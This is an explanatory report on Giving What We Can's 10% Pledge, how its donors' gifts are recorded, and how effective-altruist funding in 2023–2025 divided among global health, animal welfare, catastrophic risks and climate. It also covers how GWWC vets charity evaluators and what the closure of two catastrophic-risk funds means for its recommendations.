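# Giving What We Can and where effective altruist donations go

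## The 10% Pledge and how its donations are recorded

Effective altruism is a philosophy and social movement whose followers use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to help others most, and then try to act on the answer. Some choose their careers that way, and others give money. Giving What We Can (GWWC), one of the movement's oldest organisations, asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities and records what they give.

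The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can (GWWC) in Oxford in 2009 with Ord's wife, Bernadette Young, then a physician in training. By its own count, GWWC had 23 members at the launch, including the philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing on the duty to help the poor had inspired Ord. The founders wanted people to give a tenth of their income throughout their working lives to relieve world poverty. GWWC developed within the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Effective Ventures group of charities, and became a separate legal entity in 2024. By 2026 it had more than 11,500 pledge members.

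The 10% Pledge is public and has no legal force. GWWC called it the Giving What We Can Pledge until 2024. Since late 2023, pledgers have also been able to promise a percentage of their wealth, in which case they give whichever sum is larger. People who are not ready for a lifetime commitment can take the Trial Pledge, a promise to give at least 1% of income for a period they choose. *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) found that about one Trial Pledge in ten leads to a 10% Pledge. Most of the detailed figures on pledgers' behaviour come from this evaluation, which Whitfield wrote for GWWC's own research team.

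About 1,200 people a year took the 10% Pledge in 2020–2022, about 600 in 2023 and about 900 in 2024. According to Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, new 10% Pledges rose by 24% in 2025 and new Trial Pledges by 43%. If the 24% increase is measured from 2024, about 1,100 people took the 10% Pledge in 2025, slightly below the 2020–2022 rate.

### From poverty to any cause

The pledge was originally a promise to fight poverty. *GWWC Pledge History* (2023) compares old copies of GWWC's website in the Internet Archive. In the 2011 version, members promised to give to whichever organisations could "most effectively use it to fight poverty in developing countries". In the first half of 2014, GWWC changed this to helping people in developing countries, "now and in the years to come". The new wording allowed donations to health programmes that save lives without making anybody richer. It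 even allowed donations to work against human extinction, if the donor thought that work was worthwhile for the sake of people in developing countries alone.

Sometime between 27 November 2014 and 7 January 2015, GWWC removed all mention of the developing world from the pledge. Pledgers now promise to give to whichever organisations can best use the money "to improve the lives of others". Later edits only added blanks for the dates and the amount.

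*Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?* (Hutchinson, 2014) argued for the change on GWWC's behalf. Singer and MacAskill were each about to publish a book on effective altruism, and Hutchinson thought newcomers' enthusiasm might come to nothing unless the movement had one standard, concrete thing for them to do. Giving 10% could be that thing, but the existing pledge put off people who prioritized causes other than poverty. Members who switched from poverty to factory farming would also have had to leave GWWC, even if they gave as much and as carefully as before. GWWC had considered running two pledges side by side, but Hutchinson argued against it, partly because an earlier extra pledge, Give More Tomorrow, had mostly caused confusion.

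Hutchinson expected the change to mainly attract people who gave to animal charities. It would make little difference to donors who worried about the long-term future, since the existing wording already covered future people and GWWC already had members who gave on that basis.

Many people still disliked the idea. The longest objection was that GWWC owed its reputation to a cause that nearly every morally serious person accepts, whereas animal welfare and preventing human extinction had much less common-sense appeal. Poverty also attracted people who did not fully embrace effective altruism, and the commenter thought the movement needed them to counter its insularity. He feared that GWWC would gradually erode its mission and keep poverty as a facade. Others who commented on *Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?* thought people would take a vaguer promise less seriously. One noted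 that several people who offered to sign the new version did not plan to change what they gave, so their signatures would bring in little new money. A supporter replied that a pledge is a commitment device that makes people who already give more likely to continue. Some people had refused to sign the existing pledge only because they expected to change their minds about causes. Hutchinson reported that the members she had consulted were about evenly split.

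She had also written that GWWC planned to keep evaluating only poverty charities, broadly defined to include climate charities. GWWC later dropped that plan and now recommends charities in three areas, so the objectors were right about the direction it was taking. It is harder to tell whether the change hurt GWWC. Membership passed 1,000 in 2015 and has grown more than tenfold since, but nobody knows how many people would have joined under a poverty-only pledge.

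GWWC calls these areas "cause areas", meaning broad groups of problems that donors choose between according to their values and worldview. The three with recommended charities are global health and wellbeing, animal welfare, and the reduction of global catastrophic risk. GWWC's donation platform also includes programmes on climate change and on building up effective giving and effective altruism, though as of 2025 GWWC recommended none of these. Global catastrophic risk includes pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, and Whitfield reports only one total for the whole area, so that total doesn't show how much went to AI safety.

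### How a gift enters the records

Giving What We Can (GWWC) automatically records donations made through its online platform, whether or not the donor has taken the pledge. Pledgers who give directly to a charity can enter the donation in a personal dashboard, but GWWC tells them this is optional. It sends a reminder once a year and asks those who would rather not give details to say only whether they have kept the pledge. Donations that pledgers make elsewhere and don't enter are missing from the database.

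GWWC can verify donations made through its platform, but it relies on donors to report the rest accurately. Recurring entries are the least reliable of these reports. A pledger who gave every month could enter the donation once, and the system kept repeating it until the pledger cancelled the entry, even if they had stopped giving. Recurring entries made up about 20% of the pledge money that Whitfield analysed for 2023–2024. GWWC has since begun to require pledgers to reconfirm these entries every twelve months.

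Other errors make the recorded total too low. Until GWWC left Effective Ventures in 2024, its database missed several kinds of gift from people without a pledge: shares, payroll giving, and grants from donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money a donor has already set aside for charity. Whitfield estimated that including these gifts would add about 8% to the recorded total for non-pledgers.

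Altogether, by Giving What We Can's count, roughly 20,000 donors and pledgers record more than $80 million a year.

### Pledgers who stop recording

Most people who take the 10% Pledge are missing from the records within a year or two. Whitfield pooled those who pledged between 2013 and 2023 and fitted a curve to the share who recorded any gift at all in each year after pledging:

P(t) = 27.8% + (59.4% − 27.8%) × 0.52ᵗ

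Here t is the number of years since the pledge. In the first year, when t is 0, 59.4% of pledgers record a donation. That share then falls toward a floor of 27.8%, with the gap shrinking by 48% a year. The curve gives 44% after one year, 36% after two and 29% after five, when it is almost flat. Pledgers who record donations give fairly steady amounts, averaging about $8,500 a year.

Giving What We Can's evaluation of 2020–2022 had also described a plateau in reporting near 30%. A commenter replotted the figures and found that the decline slowed but did not stop. Even on a favourable reading, reporting still fell by about 2% a year. GWWC's researchers conceded that there was no clear plateau, but this did not worry them much at the time because the remaining pledgers were recording large enough increases in their gifts to make up for those who dropped out. Whitfield gave up that conclusion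 after seeing more data. For 2025, Giving What We Can found that attrition was faster than it had previously estimated, although pledgers who stay do give more over time.

A pledger who stops recording donations may still be giving. When the earlier attrition figures came out, several pledgers replied that this was true of them. One had kept the pledge for ten years but reported almost nothing. Another preferred one-off projects to registered charities, and admitted that these did not always add up to 10%. One of them also said that reporting has never been part of the pledge.

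Whitfield's first survey suggested that many pledgers gave without recording it. Among pledgers with no recorded gift in 2023, 48 replied, and 28 of them said they had given to highly effective charities. Unrecorded giving averaged $4,500 across all 48 respondents. If that average held for all of the roughly 5,300 pledgers with no recorded gift, the records for 2023 would have missed almost $25 million. Whitfield found this implausible because only about 10% of those surveyed had replied, and people who have kept a promise are more likely to answer a question about it.

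GWWC therefore wrote again to 50 of the pledgers who had not replied, and followed up with 25 of them on LinkedIn. Six reported their 2023 donations to highly effective charities, and all six reported zero. Most of the people who answered said they meant to give in future or had lacked the income.

Six people are too few to settle the matter. Two more said they had given but named no sum, and Whitfield left them out of the count. Even if the six were a random sample, the result would be compatible with as many as 46% of the group giving. The available figures still allow rough bounds. About 35% of 10% pledgers had a recorded gift in 2023. If the six represent everybody who ignored the first survey, only about 40% of pledgers gave to highly effective charities that year. (A later sentence in the same appendix gives 40% as the share who did *not* give, which the arithmetic does not support.)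 If the 48 earlier respondents represent them instead, the share who gave is about 73%. Whitfield argues that the truth is nearer the low end, because people who had given would have been more likely to reply to the second message. That seems right, but it is an argument about who answers surveys, with very little evidence behind it.

For tracking where donations go, the amount of money missing from the records matters more than the number of people missing from them. Whitfield's best guess is that pledgers gave 14% more than they recorded. This assumes that, among people who didn't answer the survey, gifts missing from the records and gifts wrongly included in them roughly cancel out. The alternative figure, $25 million, would be about three quarters of the roughly $33 million that the pledgers in the analysis recorded in an average year. Nobody knows which causes the unrecorded money reaches.

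### A few large donors

Giving What We Can reported that fewer than 1% of donors gave half of the recorded money in 2020–2022. Those donors numbered in the dozens, and some hundreds more gave the next 40%. In 2025, the most money came from donors who gave between $10,000 and $100,000, which implies incomes of $100,000 to $1 million if they gave a tenth.

GWWC leaves some of the largest donors out of its analyses. In its evaluation of 2020–2022, it excluded its ten largest pledge donors when estimating what a new pledge is worth. For 2023–2024, Whitfield excluded four pledgers who recorded more than $1 million a year on average, along with all gifts from any non-pledger who gave $140,000 or more in a year. Excluding those non-pledgers alone removed about $20 million, or 45% of what non-pledgers gave.

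Whitfield's reason was that GWWC seemed to have had little influence on these gifts. Two of the pledgers above $1 million answered a survey, and both said GWWC had made no difference to their giving. Of five large donors without a pledge, only one said GWWC had increased the amount they gave, by about $4,000. By 2025, however, several pledgers at the $1 million level had told GWWC that it does affect how much they give.

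Such exclusions make sense for the giving multiplier, which measures GWWC's own cost-effectiveness. The multiplier is GWWC's estimate of how many dollars it causes to go to highly effective charities for each dollar it spends, and it was 30 in 2020–2022, 6 in 2023–2024 and 7 in 2025. The exclusions make less sense for a breakdown by cause, which is meant to show where the money goes, but Whitfield applied them there too. One of the excluded gifts was $10 million to the Giving Green Fund, which supports work on climate change. Counting it would have greatly changed the cause shares for non-pledge donors.

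## Which causes receive the money

GWWC sorted its donors' gifts by cause in each of its three impact evaluations. For 2020–2022, it estimated that nearly 60% of all recorded donations went to improving human wellbeing, which it now calls global health and wellbeing. Slightly under 10% went to animal welfare and slightly over 10% to "creating a better future". The remaining 20% or so went to several causes at once or to causes GWWC could not identify. Pledgers favoured human wellbeing a little more than other donors did, giving it 65% of their money, with 7% going to animal welfare and 11% to creating a better future.

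Giving What We Can estimates that about 45% of pledge donations in 2023–2024 went to global health and wellbeing. It counted $66.9 million of pledge donations over those two years, so global health and wellbeing received roughly $15 million a year. The other categories were animal welfare, global catastrophic risk, climate change and movement building (work to spread effective giving or effective altruism).

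GWWC also classified 2025 pledge donations, but *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* (Whitfield, 2026) gives no shares and refers readers to a separate sheet for the classification. The 45% therefore describes pledgers' giving before the United States cut its foreign aid in 2025.

### Comparing the two periods

GWWC changed its method between the two evaluations, which may account for some of the fall in global health's share from 65% to 45%. For 2020–2022, it sorted by cause only the organisations that had received more than $500,000. For 2023–2024, Whitfield sorted the 100 organisations that received the most pledge money, plus 30 drawn at random from the rest, with larger recipients more likely to be chosen. The top 100 received $49.3 million, or 78% of the total. The 30 others received about $830,000, and Whitfield used them to represent the remaining 22%, or about $14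 million. If a charity that received a tenth of that $830,000 had worked on a different cause, the estimate would have assigned more than 2% of all pledge money to that cause instead.

Whitfield also excluded gifts with no traceable destination, because some pledgers had entered only a yearly total and others had paid into donor-advised funds. He assumed that these gifts were divided among causes in the same way as the rest. The earlier evaluation had kept a category for unknown and multiple causes, which held about 17% of pledge money. Without that category, global health's share in 2020–2022 would rise from 65% to 78%, making the later fall to 45% steeper. The 78% figure is probably too high, because the old category also included gifts to organisations that work on several causes, and some of those would now count as movement building. Still, excluding the untraceable gifts can't explain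 the fall in global health's share.

Relabelling might explain some of the change in global health's share. The 2020–2022 breakdown had no heading for climate change, so any climate gifts must have fallen under one of the broader headings. If some of them were counted as human wellbeing, the old figure for global health is too high. Whitfield warns that reasonable people could classify some charities differently.

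Large donors are a bigger problem. For 2020–2022, GWWC included seven of its ten largest pledge donors in its estimate of total pledge donations, whereas Whitfield left out pledgers who gave more than $1 million a year. The largest pledge donor in 2023 recorded about $7 million that year, about a fifth of what all the pledgers in Whitfield's analysis gave in an average year. Adding a donor who gave that much every year to the analysis would raise global health's share to about 55% if all the money went there, and lower it to 37% if none did. A few people could therefore account for much of the apparent change.

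Exclusions matter even more for donors without a pledge, from whom Giving What We Can counted $23.5 million over the two years. Adding back the $10 million gift to the Giving Green Fund would bring climate change to at least 30% of the total.

Pledgers probably did give a smaller share to global health in 2023–2024 than in 2020–2022, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

### All the money moved in 2025

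Pledgers provide only a small part of the money that goes through effective giving organisations. There are more than 70 of these organisations, and GWWC surveys them every year. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) estimated that they moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. These figures count only donations that pass through an organisation's own accounts on their way to a charity or fund recommended or supported by an evaluator that selects charities by how much good each dollar does. Founders Pledge, whose members are mostly entrepreneurs who promise part of their future wealth, moved about $300 million in 2025, but only about $180 million of that met this definition.

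GWWC moved about $30 million by this measure, much less than the $80 million a year in its records. Those records include gifts pledgers made elsewhere, whereas the survey counts a pledger's donation to another surveyed organisation toward that organisation's total.

Moore estimated that about 50% of the $2 billion went to global health, 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks, 10% to animal welfare and 5% to climate change. Two organisations moved roughly three quarters of the money. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder associated with effective altruism, moved about $1 billion. It was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. GiveWell, which searches for the most cost-effective ways to save and improve lives in poor countries, moved about $490 million, all of it to global health. That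 figure excludes what Coefficient Giving gave on GiveWell's recommendation, so the two totals do not overlap. All other organisations together also moved about $490 million.

Multiplying these totals by Moore's cause shares gives the following amounts, in millions of dollars:

| | All causes | Global health | Global catastrophic risks | Animal welfare | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 350 | 500 | 100 | not listed |
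| GiveWell | 490 | 490 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 490 | 196 | 98 | 49 | 98 |
| Total | 1,980 | 1,036 | 598 | 149 | 98 |

(The causes don't add up to the totals because some of the money was hard to categorise.)

Coefficient Giving supplied $500 million of the $598 million for global catastrophic risks, or about five sixths. Excluding Coefficient Giving's money, global health received $686 million of the remaining $980 million (70%), and catastrophic risks received 10%. If GiveWell is also excluded, global health's share falls to 40% and the share for catastrophic risks rises to 20%. Money from donors other than Coefficient Giving therefore still goes mainly to global health, but mostly because so many of them give through GiveWell.

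The 40% is close to the 45% for GWWC's pledgers in 2023–2024, but it doesn't represent how ordinary donors give, because Founders Pledge alone moved more than a third of the $490 million, and some of the other organisations in this group work mainly with very wealthy people.

All these figures are rough. Moore rounded the shares, sorted the money by cause with help from the AI model Claude, and worked from a spreadsheet that GWWC has not made public. Founders Pledge reports directing $196 million to its high-impact recommendations in 2025, while Moore gives about $180 million. If Moore rounded the shares to the nearest 5% and Coefficient Giving's total to the nearest $100 million, Coefficient Giving could account for about 80% to 87% of the catastrophic-risk money.

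Some funders are also missing because they did not share their figures, including at least two that matter for AI. A representative of Macroscopic Ventures, a grantmaker, wrote in the comments on GWWC's previous memo that it expected to give $30 million to $40 million that year. Moore thinks the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund probably still moves more than $10 million a year. If the two gave $50 million in 2025, all of it to reduce catastrophic risks, the catastrophic-risk share for "everyone else" would rise from 20% to about 27%, and Coefficient Giving's part of the catastrophic-risk money would fall to about 77%.

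### What changed between 2024 and 2025

Outside Coefficient Giving, the share going to catastrophic risks halved, from about 20% in 2024 to about 10% in 2025, but the amount stayed at about $100 million because the total nearly doubled. In the previous year's memo, Moore and Hoeijmakers put the 2024 total without Coefficient Giving at about $500 million, and 20% of that is $100 million. In 2025, 10% of $980 million was $98 million. With GiveWell also excluded, the amount was again about $100 million in both years (30% of $340 million in 2024 and 20% of $490 million in 2025).

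Other causes grew instead. GiveWell's total roughly doubled. Among everyone else, global health rose from about $136 million to $196 million, climate change from $51 million to $98 million, and animal welfare from $14 million to $49 million. These estimates apply the shares in the two memos to Moore's totals. One anonymous donor gave about $50 million to Giving Green, the evaluator behind the Giving Green Fund. Giving Green reported only about $30 million for 2025 because it plans to spread its grants over two years.

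Catastrophic-risk funding outside Coefficient Giving may have grown a little. Moore and Hoeijmakers listed Macroscopic Ventures among the organisations that moved more than $30 million in 2024, but Moore's 2025 figures exclude it. If the 2024 cause shares included Macroscopic's grants, the comparison makes 2025 funding look too low relative to 2024.

The share of Coefficient Giving's own money going to catastrophic risks apparently rose from 20% to 50% between 2024 and 2025, but part of that rise may come from a change in categories. In the 2024 breakdown, about 20% of its money went to "meta charities", which help indirectly, for example by raising money for other charities. The 2025 breakdown has no such category. If all the meta money had counted as catastrophic-risk money in 2024, the share would have risen only from 40% to 50%, but the dollar amount would still have roughly doubled,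 from about $260 million to $500 million. If none of it had counted, the amount would have risen from $130 million to $500 million.

The same problem affects Moore's figures for the whole network, in which the catastrophic-risk share rose from 20% to 30%. Meta charities had received about 10% in 2024, so relabelling could in principle explain the entire increase in the share, but not the entire increase in dollars, because the total grew by about 60%.

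Coefficient Giving's funding for global health also grew, from about $260 million to $350 million, even though its share fell from 40% to 35%.

### GiveWell's surge and the cuts to foreign aid

Global health's share of funding outside Coefficient Giving rose from about 60% in 2024 to 70% in 2025, mostly because GiveWell grew. But much of the new money had not reached any health programme by the end of the year. GiveWell raised $616 million between February 2025 and January 2026, 49% more than in the previous year, but the $427 million it directed to programmes was only 8% more, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*.

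Moore's $490 million is close to the $496 million that donors gave through GiveWell, up from $256 million. The rest of the $616 million went directly to charities, including $100 million from Coefficient Giving. GiveWell now tries to start each year with enough money to cover that year's grants. It began 2025 with $413 million available, nearly enough for all the grants it approved that year, so most of what donors gave in 2025 will pay for later grants.

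This changes the shares by cause. About $128 million of GiveWell's grant money in 2025 came from Coefficient Giving, which leaves roughly $300 million from other donors. Using that figure instead of the $490 million in the sum above lowers global health's share outside Coefficient Giving from 70% to about 63%. The 70% figure better reflects what donors chose in 2025, while the 63% figure is closer to what charities were promised that year.

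About 87% of the increase in donations through GiveWell came from donors who gave at least $1 million. They contributed $360 million, compared with $151 million a year earlier, and their number rose from 26 to 39. Known donors who gave less than $1 million increased their total by 23%, from about $95 million to $117 million.

The surge coincided with large cuts to foreign aid. In January 2025, the US government froze much of its roughly $75 billion foreign aid budget, about $15 billion of which was for global health. It stopped payments and ended projects already under way. Moore and Hoeijmakers cite a forecast by GiveWell's researchers that US funding for global health could fall by 50%, and global health funding overall by 35%.

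GiveWell made 25 grants worth $53 million in direct response to the cuts, about an eighth of the money it directed that year. Two thirds of the $53 million went to preventing and treating malaria, and most of the rest to malnutrition and syphilis. Some grants paid for supplies or for advice to governments, and others guaranteed payments that programmes could no longer count on. GiveWell (2026) said it looked for the best opportunities the cuts had created and did not try to replace the lost funding in general. It could not have done so anyway, because everything it raised that year was about 4% of the former US budget for global health.

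It is less clear whether the cuts also caused the surge in donations. A reader of Moore's memo suggested that they had brought in at least some of the money, but Moore was unsure. The smaller donations fit the idea quite well. The number of identified donors giving through GiveWell fell every year after 2021, from almost 42,000 to fewer than 31,000, then rose to about 35,000 in 2025. Giving increased in every size bracket. New donors gave $37 million, more than twice what new donors gave the year before.

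Returning donors provided most of the roughly $210 million increase in giving by individuals, raising their total from $251 million to $444 million. New donors provided only about $20 million. Returning donors may have given more because of the cuts, because they had become richer, or because GiveWell had persuaded them that it could spend more money well. GiveWell's figures don't separate these reasons. The cuts are a good explanation for the return of smaller donors, but the size of the surge depended on a few dozen large donors whose motives are unknown.

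### Why 2026 will look different

Global health's share will probably rise in 2026 because of Coefficient Giving. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving announced in July that it would raise its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. The $1 billion nearly doubles the total it had previously committed to them over a decade. If the rest of its giving stayed at the 2025 level, global health would rise from 35% of its total to about two thirds.

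The rest will probably change. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (September 2026), Coefficient Giving announced plans to speed up grants across its whole global health and wellbeing portfolio in 2026 and 2027. GiveWell reported in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that it had committed more than $400 million in grants by the middle of the year, nearly as much as in all of 2025, and expected the 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion.

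Coefficient Giving describes its $1 billion commitment as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". A higher share for global health in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of what most donors prefer. The large share for catastrophic risks in 2025 likewise mainly reflected one funder's choices.

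## How Giving What We Can recommends charities without ranking causes

GWWC recommends charities and funds in three cause areas without saying which is best. It lets donors choose how to divide their money among causes, whereas Coefficient Giving makes that decision for its own money.

GWWC does make some judgements about causes. According to its *How we choose which charities to recommend*, GWWC starts by asking which global problems are most pressing and solvable, which rules out most of what people give to. It picks three cause areas this way but doesn't rank them against each other.

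### Evaluating the evaluators

GWWC assesses organisations that evaluate charities and grantmakers that run funds, and calls both "evaluators". It doesn't assess charities itself. When an evaluator passes, GWWC recommends the charities the evaluator has picked or the fund it runs.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* describes how researchers decide whether to rely on a charity evaluator. They start with a general list of questions and ask the evaluator for information. They then identify the "cruxes", the questions whose answers would settle the decision, and send these to the evaluator and to outside experts for comment. After that, they investigate until they can justify a decision. Each evaluation takes about 20 researcher-days, much of it spent on planning and correspondence.

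That is very little time to judge an organisation the size of GiveWell, so GWWC checks samples of its work. In 2025 it examined GiveWell's evaluation of one top charity (Helen Keller Intl's vitamin A programme) and two of GiveWell's grants. GiveWell's work was careful and had improved on the weaknesses GWWC found in 2023, so GWWC kept relying on it.

The other evaluation that year, of the Happier Lives Institute, was a closer call. The institute is a small evaluator for donors who care more about making lives happier than about saving them. GWWC applied assumptions from the institute's recent evaluation of Taimaka, a charity that treats malnutrition, to its older evaluation of the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. Bed nets then looked roughly as cost-effective as the institute's top recommendations, though the estimate was highly uncertain. GWWC also had doubts about the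 evidence for Friendship Bench, a psychotherapy programme with low attendance and smaller measured effects than expected from the wider research. GWWC decided "not (yet)" to rely on the institute, but said reasonable people could disagree.

The institute replied in the comments on *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025). It agreed to fix its inconsistent assumptions but thought it was too early to conclude that bed nets make people much happier. Its top charities treat depression and have direct data on wellbeing, which malaria programmes mostly lack.

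GWWC took the institute's values as given and asked whether the institute's choices were reliably at least as good as GiveWell's by those values, so it did not have to decide whether happiness matters more than survival. It treats cause areas in much the same way, asking, for example, what a donor who already cares about animals should support.

GWWC judges each programme separately, so an organisation can pass with one and fail with another. In 2024 it approved Movement Grants, a fund run by Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), but not ACE's list of recommended charities. In its response to *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, ACE said it was disappointed about the charities but pleased that the changes it had made to Movement Grants since the 2023 evaluation had worked. GWWC also turned down Founders Pledge's global health fund, because it could not justifiably conclude that the fund was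 competitive with GiveWell (*Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators*).

### Recommended programmes, supported programmes and funds

These evaluations produced ten recommendations for 2026, which Giving What We Can's *Best Charities* sets out by cause area:

| Cause area | Recommended programmes | Latest evaluation by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Global health and wellbeing | Against Malaria Foundation, Malaria Consortium, Helen Keller Intl, New Incentives and two GiveWell funds | 2025 |
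| Animal welfare | Animal Welfare Fund (EA Funds) | 2023 |
| | Movement Grants (Animal Charity Evaluators) | 2024 |
| Global catastrophic risks | Long-Term Future Fund (EA Funds) | 2023 |
| | Emerging Challenges Fund (Longview Philanthropy) | 2023 |

EA Funds is a grantmaking project that now belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Longview Philanthropy mainly advises large donors. Both catastrophic-risk funds have since announced that they are closing.

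GWWC's platform also carries more than 50 programmes that it supports but does not recommend. Giving What We Can's *2025 Inclusion Criteria* requires a recommended programme to have the backing of an evaluator GWWC has vetted. A supported programme must work on a pressing problem in a reasonably promising way, carry no major risk of accidental harm, and expect to receive at least $25,000 a year through the platform. It usually must also meet two of four further tests, one of which is that it could be the most cost-effective option on some plausible worldview. GWWC hasn't examined the supported programmes deeply. It thinks a few may rival its recommendations but most are probably less cost-effective.

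GWWC runs three funds for donors who don't want to choose within a cause area. The Global Health and Wellbeing Fund passes everything to GiveWell's All Grants Fund. The Effective Animal Advocacy Fund divides its money between the two recommended animal funds, and the Risks and Resilience Fund did the same with the two catastrophic-risk funds. Donors who also can't choose a cause can give to the All Causes Bundle, which splits a gift across all three funds.

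The bundle spreads money over the causes without ranking them. By contrast, the research organisation Rethink Priorities now offers a Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and decides for the donors how much each cause should get. Moore calls the fund the first of its kind.

### Few options for catastrophic risks

Longview closed the Emerging Challenges Fund because a public fund covering several causes took sustained attention, and it thought its strength was advising major donors, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund had decided to step back, and that they closed the fund because they believed donors had trusted them in particular to use the money as intended.

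EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, in August 2026. It mostly makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals and new projects. The old fund's managers handed over about $1 million that they could have distributed themselves, which Giving What We Can considers a good sign. But the new fund has different managers and a narrower scope, so Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* page lists it as supported but not recommended.

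GWWC had planned to re-evaluate both closing funds. It had approved them in 2023 on less evidence than it had for GiveWell. To assess the Emerging Challenges Fund, GWWC read Longview's public statements, the reasoning behind a selection of its grants and some internal documents, and tried to compare the fund with the Long-Term Future Fund (Giving What We Can, 2023). But GWWC was also evaluating that fund for the first time, and the field had no established leader to compare either fund with.

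Replacements are hard to find. GWWC approached eight possible evaluators in 2026, and only one was available and ready: Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* promised a result by December and a larger set of evaluations, including one of the Transformative AI Fund, in early 2027. Until then, donors who care mainly about AI have no recommended fund that is still going to be making grants. (Giving What We Can's *Donation platform* now shows nine recommendations, one fewer than before, which is what removing the Emerging Challenges Fund alone would produce.)

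The shortage goes beyond GWWC. Moore found that, apart from Founders Pledge, no impact-focused evaluator covers AI risks or pandemics. Several grantmakers cover them, but they mostly decide where to put money and don't publish comparisons that other donors could use. Across all causes, only nine public-facing evaluators and grantmakers have at least three full-time staff doing this work.

The closures also leave the Risks and Resilience Fund with nowhere to send much of its money. In their final grant rounds, the two closing funds will spend what donors gave before October 2026. Some later donations may go to nuclear weapons policy if that fund passes its evaluation, but the rest will wait for the 2027 evaluations. If nothing passes, GWWC's researchers expect to choose projects themselves with experts' help. The grants for 2025 listed on Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* come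 to roughly $1.3 million, a small sum compared with the more than $80 million a year that GWWC's donors record.

### Whether donors follow the advice

GWWC measures this with its effectiveness coefficient, the share of donations that reach charities it counts as highly effective. For 2023–2024, Whitfield counted a gift if GWWC recommended the recipient in the year of the gift, if the recipient was a programme GWWC supports, if another impact-focused evaluator currently recommended it, or if it made an important contribution to effective giving, for example by raising money for effective charities.

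Of the pledge money that went to the top 100 recipients, 91.1% met this standard. In the random sample of smaller recipients, only 52.4% did. Weighting the two by their shares of all pledge money gives the figure for recorded donations:

(0.778 × 91.1%) + (0.222 × 52.4%) = 82.5%

Whitfield then added the 14% that he thinks pledgers gave without recording it. He assumed that these gifts were half as likely to meet the standard, since people who don't use GWWC's platform may agree with it less about charities:

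(82.5% + 0.14 × 41.25%) ÷ 1.14 = 77.4%

The 50% discount is a guess, but it doesn't change the answer much. With no discount the answer would be 82.5%, and if none of the unrecorded money had met the standard it would be about 72%.

The definition of "highly effective" matters more, because it includes every programme GWWC supports, even those it doesn't recommend. GWWC hasn't looked at those closely and thinks most of them are weaker than the ones it recommends. When Whitfield counted only recommended programmes, the share of recorded pledge donations fell to 50%, and among the smaller recipients it was below 6%.

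Donors without a pledge did better, with 73% of their money going to recommended programmes and nearly all of it meeting the wider standard. Their recorded gifts go through GWWC's platform, where every option has already met its criteria, while pledgers also report gifts they made elsewhere. The difference therefore doesn't show that donors without a pledge take more notice of GWWC.

The 50% figure, down from 67% in 2020–2022, also depends on a list that was shrinking. GWWC recommended more than 20 charities and more than 10 funds in 2023, but only five of each in 2024, mostly because it had changed how it did its research. A pledger could therefore drop out of the count while still giving to the same charity.

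Some of the money would have gone to recommended charities anyway, since GiveWell recommends the same health charities to everyone. Whitfield estimated from surveys that only about a third of pledge donations happened because of GWWC. Most of the money goes to charities that GWWC approves of, but the figures give much less evidence about whether donors consult its current list.

### What neutrality means

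People in effective altruism often use "cause-neutral" to mean either cause-impartiality or cause-agnosticism. Vasco Grilo, who commented on GWWC's 2025 evaluation, took the distinction from Stefan Schubert, a researcher who has written about effective altruism. Cause-impartiality means choosing causes by an impartial estimate of how much good they do, so a cause-impartial donor can conclude that one cause is a hundred times better than another. Cause-agnosticism means being unsure how causes compare.

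Whitfield had written that GWWC aims to be "somewhat worldview/cause neutral" and therefore sorts recipients into two groups, effective and not effective (or unknown). Grilo pointed out that this treats a dollar to any effective charity as worth the same, which is closer to agnosticism than neutrality. He was right about the terms, though GWWC's position isn't quite agnosticism either, because an organisation can decline to publish a ranking even if everybody who works there has one.

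GWWC gives practical reasons for not ranking causes. Its donors have different values, and it wants to help each of them do as much good as possible by their own standards. Giving What We Can (2026) describes its platform as the only "worldview-diverse" one for effective giving in the United States and Britain. It also wants a million pledgers, and a ranking would imply that many of the people it hopes to recruit care about the wrong thing. GWWC dropped the pledge's commitment to fighting poverty partly for a similar reason, to make room for people with other priorities.

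Treating all effective charities alike has a cost, which Whitfield acknowledged: on any one worldview, the giving multiplier is lower than the published figure. A rough calculation shows how much lower. Suppose a donor thinks that money for one cause does *k* times as much good as money for any other, and that a share *s* of the money GWWC raises goes to that cause. Measured in dollars for the favoured cause, the 2025 multiplier of 7 becomes

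7 × (s + (1 − s)/k)

For a donor who favours global health, which received 45% of the money in 2023–2024, the multiplier is about 3.5 if *k* is 10. With the same *k*, it is about 1.4 for a donor who favours reducing catastrophic risks, based on the nearest available share, the 11% that pledgers gave to "creating a better future" in 2020–2022. That donor would get only slightly more from giving a dollar to GWWC than from giving it straight to the cause. Whitfield said this problem is one reason GWWC aims for an overall multiplier of 5, even though anything above 1 might seem worthwhile. At exactly 5, the second donor would about break even.

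The objection to GWWC's approach is that a donor who sees three areas side by side may assume they are about equally good, when the differences between them may be very large. Whitfield himself writes that cost-effectiveness can vary widely even among highly effective charities in one cause area. The objection has more force if advanced AI is near. EA Funds (2026) argues that money for AI safety matters now even if much more is on its way. On that view, holding donations until 2027 reduces the good they do. This mainly affects donors who share the view, because people who give to buy bed nets don't face the same delay.

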